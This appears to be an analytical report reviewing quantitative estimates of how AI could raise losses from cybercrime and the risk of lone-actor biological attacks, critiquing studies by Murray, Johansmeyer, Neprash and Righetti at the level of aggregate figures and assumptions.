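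Reported losses grew by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if all the losses that victims recognised as AI-related were new that year, they would account for only about a fifth of the increase. Either most of the growth has other causes, or victims are failing to recognise most of the AI use.

### From test results to dollars

Another approach is to ask experts what an AI model's test results would mean for a real attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) piloted this approach at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. In their scenario, a criminal gang uses targeted emails and malware to break into a very large American company. They studied only one step, developing and deploying the malware.

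Professional forecasters had estimated that, without AI, the gang had a 25% chance of success at this step. The experts then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The fastest human team had solved the easiest of the five in 7 minutes and the hardest in 330. For each task, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success if this were the hardest task its AI model could solve. Their estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve all of Cybench.

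Because the probabilities of the attack's steps are multiplied together, raising one step's probability from 25% to 30–35% raises the expected harm of the whole scenario by 20% to 40%, if nothing else changes. The evidence is thin, though. Only seven experts answered every question, in a two-hour workshop, and they disagreed widely. The analysis also left out two people who had misread the question.

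Nine months later, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modeled nine complete attacks, from amateur phishing to spying by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

The example they explain most fully is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. They start from about 700 criminal groups and individuals who use other people's ransomware, and narrow this down by size, target and method to about 10 gangs of ten people. They settle on 200 attempts a year for each gang, between an estimate of 150 based on working time and one of 350 based on past attacks. The chance of success, 6.4%, is the product of the chances at each stage. A successful attack costs the victim $650,000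 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, because about 30% of victims pay and those who pay lose about $550,000. This gives

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $815,000 ≈ $104 million a year.

(Murray and colleagues round the damage to $0.8 million and get $102 million.)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the inputs for AI-assisted attacks by playing five security experts with different backgrounds. The estimates cover two levels of AI: the best available in October 2025, and a future model able to solve every task in Cybench and in BountyBench, a test that uses real software flaws. The table multiplies the most likely values of the inputs, as the baseline calculation does.

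| Input | No useful AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Expected damage per year | $104 million | about $260 million | about $600 million |

No single input changes very much, but together the changes multiply the damage by about 2.5 with the AI of late 2025 and by nearly 6 with the stronger model. The higher chance of success contributes the most in both cases.

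These multiples are rough. Murray and colleagues warn that multiplying most likely values does not produce a proper average, so they also run a simulation. For the AI of late 2025, its 90% interval runs from $8.8 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of about 200. The simulation's most likely total is $103 million. This shouldn't be compared with the $104 million baseline to conclude that AI adds no damage, because the most likely value of such a skewed distribution is far below its mean. It is fairer to compare it with the simulation's own figure for the stronger AI, $196 million, which suggests that damage would roughly double between the two levels.

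Nine human experts estimated the same scenario and expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, attributes the gap to the simulated experts' doubts about whether a model that can solve every Cybench puzzle would be much use to a real attacker. Those doubts are reasonable, because real attacks can also involve deceiving employees and negotiating ransoms, which neither test measures. The paper also reports that the simulated experts gave similar answers whichever of the two tests they saw, though those answers could still be wrong.

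The AI of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine models. The largest increase was in amateur phishing, where the simulated experts thought AI was already good at researching victims and writing personalized emails. Expected damage fell in the other two models, which covered ransomware against large companies and state spying. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers, and partly to a flaw in the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, and cutting off the high end of a skewed range lowers its mean.

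It would be a mistake to apply a multiple of 2.5 to all cybercrime, because the ransomware scenario makes up about 0.02% of the $500 billion baseline, and Murray and colleagues picked scenarios in which they expected AI to help. They also assume that every attacker in a scenario uses AI fully, that safeguards never stop them, and that defenders don't adapt. These choices push the estimate up. But AI models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the middle column probably understates how much the best ones could now help an attacker.

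The number of victims that ransomware gangs claimed rose in 2025. This fits the prediction of more successful attacks, but nobody knows how much of the rise was due to AI.

For now the models are more useful for finding weak points than for estimating a total. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, suggests using such models to find the steps that hold attackers back, so that defenders know where to concentrate. For example, if breaking into the network is the hard part and AI makes it easier, spending on preventing break-ins will probably do more good than spending on faster recovery.

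### AI also helps defenders

Lukosiute and colleagues point out that security companies, like criminals, have a strong commercial reason to adopt AI. It can help these companies find and fix software flaws before anyone exploits them, and spot suspicious activity. If AI would raise losses by 20% with no response from defenders, but AI defences prevent a quarter of the resulting losses, then losses end up 10% lower than before (1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90). The AI increment is then negative, and yearly losses of $400 billion would fall by $40 billion.

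An estimate of AI's net effect has to include spending on defence, as the $500 billion baseline does. If an extra $50 billion a year in security spending reduced losses by $40 billion, the total cost of cybercrime would still rise by $10 billion.

Murray and colleagues left defensive improvements out of their models because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster. This is plausible, at least in the short run, because a gang can try a new tool the day it appears, while a hospital has to test a software update before trusting it with patient records. But attackers may not stay ahead permanently, and when a software company fixes a flaw before release, it protects every customer. Defenders probably have less of an advantage against fraud, because it exploits people's judgement, which a software update can't fix.

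Better defence will also help some victims much more than others. Large companies and rich countries account for most of the world's security spending. Lukosiute and colleagues expect small and medium-sized businesses, poorly funded government agencies, health systems and organisations in developing countries to benefit less. Many of them are slow to install existing fixes. Murray and colleagues cite British government figures suggesting that 10% of devices may still lack a fix four months after its release. Finding flaws faster does little for the owners of those devices and may hurt them, because criminals can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs.

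In the ransomware models, too, AI increases both the number of gangs attacking small companies and the number of successful attacks on them, while the increases for large companies are modest. Better protection at large companies could also push gangs towards easier targets. Total losses could therefore fall even as losses rise among the victims least able to afford them, since a large bank's savings might outweigh the losses of hundreds of small firms.

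## Can cyber attacks cause a catastrophe?

A cyber attack could plausibly cause trillions of dollars of damage, but none has come close. The costliest attack of the past fifteen years cost about $10 billion, or 2% of what cybercrime costs the world in an ordinary year. Researchers have linked attacks on hospitals to only dozens of deaths. Extreme harm from cyber attacks therefore seems possible, but mainly as financial loss, and there is little reason so far to expect them to kill as many people as a severe epidemic.

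### The costliest events so far

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 events since 1998 that each hit many victims and cost them at least $800 million in total, in 2025 dollars. Johansmeyer collected 93 published estimates and chose one figure for each event. The table shows the two largest events, the two best known and the four most recent. The last column compares each loss, in 2025 dollars, with the $500 billion that cybercrime costs in a typical year.

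| Event | Loss at the time | In 2025 dollars | Basis of the figure | Share of yearly losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig, 2003 | $37 billion | $73 billion | Security firm, no published method | 15% |
| MyDoom, 2004 | $38 billion | $72.8 billion | Same firm | 15% |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | $13 billion | White House estimate | 2.6% |
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion | $5.2 billion | Risk-modelling firm | 1% |
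| MOVEit, 2023 | $1 billion | $1 billion | Johansmeyer's judgement | 0.2% |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion | Owner's forecast of its own costs | 0.3% |
| CDK, 2024 | $1 billion | $1 billion | Consultants' estimate for car dealers | 0.2% |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion | Lower of two expert estimates | 0.3% |

The two largest figures, for the email worms SoBig and MyDoom, are among the least reliable. Both agree with estimates from mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear. Johansmeyer oddly counts this criticism in the firm's favour. Another source puts losses from MyDoom at $4 billion to $22 billion. Johansmeyer's inflation adjustment also nearly doubles the 2003 figures, although American consumer prices have risen by only about 75% since then.

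NotPetya was malware that Russian military intelligence released in 2017. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data. The White House's estimate of $10 billion in damage is the standard figure, though RAND's estimates run from $3 billion to $57 billion. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the shipping company Maersk reported losses of $200 million to $300 million, FedEx $300 million, the food company Mondelez about $150 million and the software company Nuance $68 million. Johansmeyer's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* puts the damage in Ukraine at $560 million. Together these come to less than $1.4 billion. The drug maker Merck may have lost more than any of the other companies, but unless many other victims lost billions of dollars between them, the White House figure is too high.

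WannaCry was ransomware that spread by itself between computers. The $4 billion estimate of its losses comes from Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk, and news outlets have repeated it. Lukosiute and colleagues give a high estimate of $10 billion, citing an earlier article by Johansmeyer, but they may have confused WannaCry with NotPetya.

The 2024 figures have different problems. Change Healthcare processes medical payments in the United States, and the $1.6 billion is the highest cost its owner forecast for itself, so it leaves out losses to the hospitals and pharmacies that couldn't get paid. The CrowdStrike losses came from a faulty update that the security company sent its customers, which crashed their computers, and not from an attack. One firm put the loss at $5.4 billion, but Johansmeyer preferred a lower estimate because it fitted better with what insurers expected to pay.

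His list runs to 2025, but its latest events are from 2024. It leaves out attacks on a single victim. Otherwise, the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which cost about $2.5 billion, would rank above all three of the 2024 events.

Johansmeyer's 24 figures add up to about $356 billion over 27 years, which is less than one year of ordinary cybercrime losses. The average is $13 billion a year, or under 3% of ordinary annual losses. Large events have therefore contributed very little to the total so far, and this would be true even if every figure were too low by half.

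### How many people have cyber attacks killed?

The best evidence comes from American hospitals. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of ransomware attacks to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. According to an earlier version of the paper, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, the data cover 74 attacks between 2016 and 2021, which affected 163 hospitals. The number of patients treated fell by between a sixth and a quarter in the first week of an attack and recovered within about three weeks.

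The researchers compared deaths among patients who were in hospital when an attack began with deaths among patients who had left in the previous five weeks. The first group would have been sicker even without an attack, because people with long stays are more likely to be in hospital on any given day. So the researchers measured the same gap in deaths at hospitals that were not under attack, and attributed only the difference between the two gaps to ransomware.

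About 3.7% of patients in the sample died in hospital. Neprash and colleagues found that an attack raised this by 1.27 percentage points compared with similar hospitals elsewhere in the state, and by 1.40 points compared with hospitals that were attacked later. Those are increases of 34% and 38%, or roughly one extra death for every 70 to 80 patients in hospital when the attack began. The estimates are imprecise, and the standard error for the lower one implies a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 2.1 points. Without the two largest attacks, the estimates fall to 1.15 and 1.26 points and become less certain.

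In the earlier version, McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. If ransomware kills patients who would otherwise have lived for years, those deaths should rise too. Some of the extra deaths may have been among people who would have died within weeks anyway, or the effect may have been too small to detect among the larger number of deaths that this measure includes. The study also covers only patients with traditional Medicare, so it provides little evidence about younger people.

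The estimated death toll from ransomware is small. SecureWorld (2024) reports an estimate that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021, or roughly 7 to 11 a year. At Righetti's value of about $8.75 million per statistical life, those deaths represent a loss of $60 million to $100 million a year. If the number across all patients were ten times as high, the loss would still be at most $1 billion a year, far below the financial cost of cybercrime.

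Evidence from other countries is mostly about individual cases. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 studies from 13 countries, along with accounts by patients and staff on Reddit. It lists 316 kinds of harm, including delayed stroke care and interrupted cancer treatment, but gives no average effect because the studies measured such different things. It cites one confirmed death and 170 reports of patient harm after a 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for British hospitals. Confirmed cases are bound to undercount the harm, because it is very hard to prove that a particular patient would have lived if the computers had worked.

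WannaCry infected more than 80 British hospitals at once, but it disrupted them less than a typical attack disrupts an American hospital. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6%, with no significant change in activity across the health service as a whole.

These numbers also allow a rough estimate of the deaths from a much larger attack. Suppose half a million people are in American hospitals on a given day and an attack disables every hospital. At the rate Neprash and colleagues measured, 6,000 to 7,000 of them would die as a result. The true toll would probably be higher, because patients could not be sent to other hospitals, as they normally are during an attack. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals absorbed almost all the displaced emergency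 patients, and Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths at those hospitals. Even if the death rate were ten times as high, the toll would be in the tens of thousands rather than the millions.

### How insurers model a disaster that has not happened

Insurers that cover thousands of companies against cyber attack need to know what would happen if many claimed at once. They can't work this out from past losses, so they write a scenario, estimate its effect on the economy and assign it a probability.

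Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated the economic loss from a hypothetical cyber attack on a major financial payments system (Lloyd's, 2023). They compared the world's output over five years with what it would have been without the attack, at three levels of severity. The average loss across the three levels, weighted by probability, is $3.5 trillion.

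| Severity | Output lost over five years | Probability | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | $73 billion |
| Severe | about $9 trillion | 0.50% | $46 billion |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | $19 billion |
| Total | | 3.94% | $138 billion |

Lloyd's rounds the expected loss to $140 billion. Its announcement does not state the loss in the severe case, but the weighted average implies about $9 trillion. More than half of the expected loss comes from the mildest case, because it is much more likely than the others.

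It is unclear whether the $140 billion expected loss covers one year or five. The announcement describes the probabilities as the chance of an attack in the next five years, which would make the expected loss $28 billion a year. But it also describes the mildest case as a 1-in-30-year event, which would have about a 16% chance of happening within five years, not the stated 3.32%. Lloyd's *Research methodology* is similarly inconsistent, defining the probability as covering five years but calling the expected loss an "average annual loss". If the probabilities are yearly, the expected loss is $140 billion a year.

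The return periods make the yearly reading somewhat more likely, but both are possible. Under either reading, the scenario adds less than the $500 billion cost of ordinary cybercrime, either $28 billion (about 6%) or $140 billion (28%). The two estimates are similar enough for a rough comparison, although the Lloyd's model counts lost output and Lukosiute and colleagues mostly leave it out. This is also only one of many scenarios that could happen.

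The probabilities deserve much less confidence than their two decimal places suggest. Nobody has observed an attack like this, so modellers have to rely on judgement to estimate its likelihood. Lloyd's presents its scenarios as a way to think about plausible futures, not as accurate predictions. It also sells a large share of the world's cyber insurance, and its announcement promotes insurance as part of the answer. According to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*, the British government's research found a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely.

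Other scenarios give very different losses. The University of Delaware's *Concerted Global Cyber Attack Could Disrupt Global Economy* describes a model of a ransomware outbreak that hits 600,000 businesses within 24 hours and costs almost $200 billion. In a 2015 Lloyd's scenario, which Johansmeyer cites, an attack blacks out the northeastern United States and costs from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion.

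Lloyd's and Cambridge modelled a pandemic in the same series. Captive International's *Lloyd's publishes new pandemic risk scenario* gives the average loss as $13.6 trillion over five years and the worst case as $41.7 trillion, or 6.4% of the world's output over that period. The worst cyber case, at $16 trillion, would be about 2.5%. The average pandemic would therefore cause about four times as much lost output as the average payments attack, and the worst pandemic less than three times as much as the worst attack. But these figures exclude the value of the lives lost, which would account for most of the difference between the two disasters.

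### Why the worst case may be limited

Johansmeyer thinks forecasts of a cyber catastrophe are exaggerated, mainly because people can reverse most of the damage. After a hurricane, workers have to clear debris and repair tens of thousands of separate places, and Johansmeyer argues that recovering from a cyber attack requires nothing similar. A company can often reload its systems from backups, and once someone has written a fix for a flaw, everyone can install it. The harm depends heavily on how long systems stay down, so faster recovery reduces the loss.

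Variety in software also limits an attack. Malware that exploits a flaw in one product does nothing to computers that don't run that product, and an attack on everything at once would need many separate flaws. Using a flaw also tends to reveal it, and once defenders have patched it, it no longer works against up-to-date systems. Johansmeyer cites the political scientist Max Smeets, who calls cyber weapons short-lived because their ability to do harm declines quickly.

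Criminals and states also have reasons to avoid causing a catastrophe. A criminal gang needs victims who can still pay, so it would lose income if it destroyed the banking system. A state that attacked American infrastructure on a large scale would risk a military response, and the political scientist Erik Gartzke has argued that only a state willing to fight the United States conventionally would find such an attack worthwhile. Groups that want destruction for its own sake don't have these reasons for restraint, but they have so far had much less skill than states.

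The historical record seems to support this. In Johansmeyer's data, 82% of the losses since 1998 came before 2005. No event since 2009 has reached the $14.8 billion average for the whole period, although the world now depends far more on computers. Even 2003, the worst year, cost less than half as much as natural disasters did in 2024. In *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, Johansmeyer counts four events in 16 months but puts their combined damage at only $5.7 billion.

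But the apparent decline may not be real, because it depends on the figures from the early 2000s, which are the most likely to be inflated. If those figures are inflated, Johansmeyer is right that past events were manageable, but there is much less evidence that events are getting smaller.

Twenty-seven years of data is too little to tell us much about very rare events. If a trillion-dollar attack had a 1% chance of happening each year, there would be a 76% chance of seeing none in 27 years. The record is more useful for ruling out frequent disasters. Attacks costing $3.5 trillion each would have to happen about once every seven years to match the $500 billion a year lost to ordinary cybercrime, and the chance of 27 years without one would then be under 2%. Attacks costing $16 trillion each would only have to happen once every 32 years, and there would be a 42% chance of seeing none. So expected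 losses from very large attacks are unlikely to have been as high as losses from ordinary cybercrime, unless those attacks are both enormous and very rare. The record also can't rule out a change in the risk.

### Why it may not be

The four most recent events on Johansmeyer's list all harmed organisations through a shared supplier. MOVEit is a program for transferring files, Change Healthcare handled payments for much of American medicine, and CDK provides the software that many car dealers run on. CrowdStrike's software protects companies in almost every industry. When thousands of organisations depend on one product, differences between their other systems don't protect them. The losses from all four events were small for a catastrophe, perhaps because each supplier served only one function or recovered fairly quickly. An attacker who targeted a supplier with more essential customers,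 and wanted to keep it offline, could do much more damage.

Power and water systems are a more serious exception to the argument about reversibility. If an attack damages generators or large transformers, engineers have to replace them, and there may be few spares. A long blackout could also stop water pumps, fuel deliveries and hospitals at the same time, which makes it the most plausible way for a cyber attack to kill large numbers of people. Johansmeyer finds it hard to give such extreme scenarios much credibility, because modellers have so little data to extrapolate from. But the lack of data is a much better reason to distrust the modellers' exact numbers than to think the events can't happen.

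AI could ease the shortage of skilled people that has helped to limit attacks. A human team can break into only so many networks at once. If AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) could do the same work, one group might attack thousands of organisations in the same week, use a different flaw in each, and attack again as soon as a victim restored its systems. Recovery would also take longer, because companies usually hire outside specialists after an attack and there are too few to help everyone at once. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that a large rise in ordinary attacks could become a systemic risk by straining defenders and eroding trust in digital services.

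The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models by having them attack simulated company networks, from the first break-in to full control. Repeated success would show that a model can link many steps together without an expert's help, the skill a mass attack would need. That would be a good reason to take the risk of a mass attack seriously, but the tests don't measure how much money one would cost.

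The loss from a mass attack is roughly the number of organisations it stops, multiplied by how many days they are down and what each loses per day. If 1,000 companies each lose $1 million a day for ten days, the total is $10 billion, about the same as NotPetya. A test on one simulated network helps to estimate only how many organisations an attacker could stop, and that estimate depends on whether real networks are as weak as the simulated one and whether anyone is monitoring them. The test doesn't measure how good the victims' backups are or whether their customers can buy from someone else. The $3.5 trillion loss in the Lloyd's scenario is 350 times as large, so an attack would need to stop far more companies, keep them down for much longer, or hit something the rest of the economy can't do without, such as a payments system.

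## How is the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack calculated?

Righetti multiplies six estimates and concludes that lone actors have about a 0.15% chance of causing an epidemic in a given year. If AI could coach people with little laboratory experience, he thinks the chance would rise to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. All these figures depend heavily on a guess about how many people would attempt such an attack, and his appendix supports a much lower number than the one he uses.

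In the model, a "lone actor" is one to five people who are not taking orders from a terrorist organisation or a state. An "epidemic" is an outbreak of a contagious disease that causes more than 10,000 extra deaths within three years.

### The six inputs

Three of the inputs determine how many people could carry out an attack, and a fourth is the share of them who would try. Righetti estimates these four inputs separately for three groups, because he expects a trained biologist to be far more likely to succeed than a novice. The last two inputs, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does, are the same for all three groups. The table shows his central values for the first four inputs and their products.

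| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could do the laboratory work | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share of those who would get past other obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People able to succeed | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
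| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.59% | 0.16% | 0.03% |

Together the three groups have about a 0.77% chance of producing an attack each year, or one attack every 130 years. Righetti gives an attack a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, so the chance of an epidemic is about 0.15% a year. He expects an epidemic to kill 2.5 million people. Multiplying these two figures gives about 3,800 expected deaths a year, but he reports 2,000, which is the median of his simulations.

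PhDs make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model but account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk.

The number of people is the best-supported part of the estimate. To count the PhDs, Righetti multiplies 2,600 new American graduates a year by 16 years, keeps the roughly 60% who have enough money, and multiplies by 3.5 to cover the world. That gives about 90,000, which he raises to 150,000 after checking other sources.

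Experts disagree much more about the laboratory work. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought that even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could manage. An earlier panel of 12 experts gave novices a 0% to 5% chance of success and highly skilled people 55% to 75%. Righetti also tried comparisons with other technical tasks, including surgery and flying gliders, but the resulting limits for novices ranged from almost zero to 85%, which is too wide to rule out much.

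The risk depends heavily on how long people keep trying. Righetti uses studies of past terrorists and a survey to estimate that, of those who put in one month of effort, about a third would last three months and only 8% a year. Novices need a long time to learn, so most would give up before they had a realistic chance of success. AI would therefore have to speed up their learning a great deal within the first three to six months to make much difference to the total risk.

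The third row of the table covers everything outside the laboratory that could stop an attacker, including the police. Righetti's summary tables label it as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but he uses it in his calculation as the share who get through. He compares it with other difficult crimes. Two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured their target, whereas 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded. He writes that he settled on 50% for people without a PhD, but he uses 26% in the model. With 50%, the baseline would rise only from 0.15% to 0.19%, but the figure with AI would nearly double.

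The 20% chance of an epidemic is harder to check. Righetti relies largely on private conversations with experts and withholds some details because they are sensitive. The experts and forecasters he surveyed split into two camps on a central part of the question, so he gives their answers little weight.

Righetti estimates the number of deaths from the history of natural epidemics, with a 90% interval of 100,000 to 10 million. An attacker might choose the pathogen that is easiest to make, which could cause a milder epidemic than a typical natural one, or might deliberately look for a worse pathogen. He assumes that these two possibilities roughly balance.

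### What AI changes

The main AI scenario requires two test results. First, in a randomised trial, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who succeed at the laboratory work within three months. Second, a panel chosen by the American national security community rates graduates' AI-assisted plans as satisfactory. Righetti then changes the inputs as follows.

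| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 (no change) | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.59% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.03% → 1.0% |

The chance of an attack rises to about 5.6% a year, and the chance of an epidemic to about 1.1%, compared with 1.05% in Righetti's simulation. In his simulation, the number of people able to succeed rises from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. People with PhDs now account for only about a fifth of the risk.

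The laboratory trial would directly measure only one of these changes, the rise from 1% to 11% for graduates. If that were the only change, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 0.47%, three times the baseline. The rest of the increase comes from Righetti's judgement that AI would also help the other two groups, and that more people would try if they thought they could succeed. Without the assumption that more people would try, the yearly chance would be 0.68% instead of 1.1%, so this assumption accounts for nearly half of the increase due to AI.

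The second test result does not affect the numbers, because Righetti leaves the share of people who get past other obstacles unchanged. He reasons that people who need AI to reach the required standard would probably be less capable than those who could reach it alone, and assumes this cancels out the help AI gives them.

Because the model multiplies its inputs, raising two of them together adds more expected deaths than the two separate increases combined. According to Righetti, raising graduates' laboratory success to 10% alone would leave expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising the number who would try to one per million alone would leave them below 33,000. Doing both would take them above 100,000.

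In a second scenario, AI or some other technology also helps identify more dangerous pathogens. Righetti raises the chance that an attack starts an epidemic from 20% to 30%, and the deaths from an epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. Expected deaths reach 52,000 a year, or 50,000 more than the baseline. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, so nearly all the extra harm comes from epidemics being deadlier.

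The 90% intervals for all these results are very wide. In the main AI scenario, the interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic runs from 0.15% to 13%. Over a decade, that means a chance of at least one epidemic attack between 1.5% and about 75%.

### Who would try?

The share of people who would try to cause an epidemic is the weakest input, because very few people have ever done anything like this, and those who have usually keep it secret. Righetti counts someone as trying if they spend at least a month in a given year on a serious effort.

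Biological terrorist attacks killed nine people worldwide between 1970 and 2019, five of them through letters posted in the United States in 2001. One database lists 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, of which 263 succeeded. Individuals seeking biological agents or toxins made only 48 of these attempts, and 10 of those succeeded. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, but failed several times to make biological agents and turned to a chemical one. CNAS (2024), a think tank in Washington, calls the record of attempts by lone actors, terrorists and apocalyptic groups "unnerving", though their intentions are more unnerving than their results.

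This record can't confirm or refute Righetti's baseline. Even if the yearly chance of an epidemic attack were 1.4%, the top of his interval, there would be about a 49% chance of no such attack in 50 years.

Righetti therefore looks at several kinds of indirect evidence. The table shows each as the number of people per million who would try in a given year.

| Evidence | Would try in a given year, per million |
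|---|---|
| Graduates known to have pursued biological agents, 1993–2024 | 0.01 |
| Plots to kill American presidents, main text | 0.1 |
| Plots to kill American presidents, appendix | 0.0025 |
| People with extreme beliefs who might act on them | 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Overall estimate in the appendix | 0.001 |
| Rate for graduates in the model | 0.03 |

The first figure is based on 13 people in the database who pursued biological agents other than toxins. About half of those whose education is known had a degree, so Righetti divides half of 13 by 30 years and by 21 million graduates. The true figure could be lower, because most of the 13 may not have wanted an epidemic, or higher, because many plots never become public.

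The main text and the appendix should give the same rate of plots against presidents. There were 32 plots over more than 75 years, in a country with an average of about 175 million adults. That works out to one plot per 400 million adults per year, which is the rate in the appendix. The main text gives 32 plots per 400 million, which seems to be a mistake and makes these plots look about as common as mass shootings in the United States.

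For the beliefs estimate, Righetti uses the size of online communities to guess how many Americans hold views that might justify an epidemic, then multiplies that number by the share of other extremists who turn to violence. He treats the result as a minimum because some attackers have no ideology.

The appendix's central estimate is that about one person in a billion would try in a given year, with a range from one in 5 billion to one in 50 million. The model's rate for graduates is 30 times as high. Expected deaths are proportional to the model's rates, so dividing all three groups' rates by 30 would lower the baseline to about 70 deaths a year and the main AI scenario to about 470. Both figures are below the lower bounds of Righetti's 90% intervals.

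He may still be right to use the higher rate. Public records show about eight incidents in the United States this century involving one toxin, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it, which is over 30 times the recorded rate. If plots to cause an epidemic were under-recorded by as much, that would close the gap, but this is a guess based on a different weapon.

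Past cases offer another test of the model's rates. Applied to everyone in the three groups, the rates imply that about 2.6 people a year worldwide would attempt an attack, or roughly 80 over 30 years, and that most would fail. Righetti cites a review of past cases which suggests that only two or three attackers since 1970 would have tried to cause an epidemic if they could. For both numbers to be right, nearly all such attempts would have to go unnoticed. Alternatively, the rates could be accurate only for people with the skills to succeed, who might be more tempted to try.

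Another problem with comparisons to other kinds of violence is that people who want to kill usually have easier ways to do it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the average American mass shooter has no particular expertise or resources, and asks whether he would choose a biological weapon over bullets if he had the chance. Most terrorists also want attention for a cause, and a contagious disease could kill the people they claim to fight for.

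On the other hand, some doomsday cults and people who hate humanity would want to kill indiscriminately. Someone acting alone has fewer allies to worry about, and a weapon nobody has used before might appeal to someone who wants to shock the world. Terrorism also comes in waves, so one well-publicised attempt could inspire others. If so, an average based on quiet decades would greatly underestimate the risk during a wave.

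Righetti doesn't expect further research to narrow this range much. Intelligence agencies may know about plots that never became public, but outsiders can't check what they know.

### What the reviewers thought

Six experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti chose the experts partly for their differing views and asked everyone to spend about five hours on the task. They read a draft of his reasoning, estimated a range for each input, and saw the final estimate their answers implied. They could then give a different estimate if they didn't trust the model, and revise it after seeing the group's results.

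| | Righetti | Reviewers (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, main AI scenario | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, main AI scenario | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

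The reviewers' estimate of the increase due to AI is therefore about 6,000 deaths a year, half of Righetti's 12,000. Righetti's abstract on the website of GovAI, the research organisation that published his work, gives a different figure of about 10,000 deaths, with the chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

Righetti's reviewers had already seen his estimates when they gave their own, so their agreement with him is weaker support than it looks. People who read a careful argument for 2,000 deaths are likely to give a similar estimate. Righetti acknowledges this, and points out that a larger survey whose participants hadn't seen his estimates gave a similar baseline of about 0.3% a year.

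The reviewers also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. For several inputs, some reviewers' 90% intervals didn't overlap. At least four reviewers argued about whether technical education makes people more likely to turn to terrorism or less likely, for instance because they are better off. One reviewer didn't think AI would solve a lone attacker's technical problems at all, while another expected it to have a stronger effect than most people did. At least one considered assuming that AI would lead more people to attempt an attack, but decided this was too speculative.

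The experts' median for the yearly chance of an epidemic tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. This can happen in such a small group because the people in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the next. In the scenario with more dangerous pathogens, the experts' median was 68,000 deaths a year, higher than Righetti's 52,000.

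### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out states, organised groups, accidents and agents that don't spread from person to person. Righetti suggests treating his results as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI systems this capable. That reasonably describes the model's scope, but the true risk could still be below 14,000 deaths a year, because the estimate for lone actors could be too high by more than the missing threats would add.

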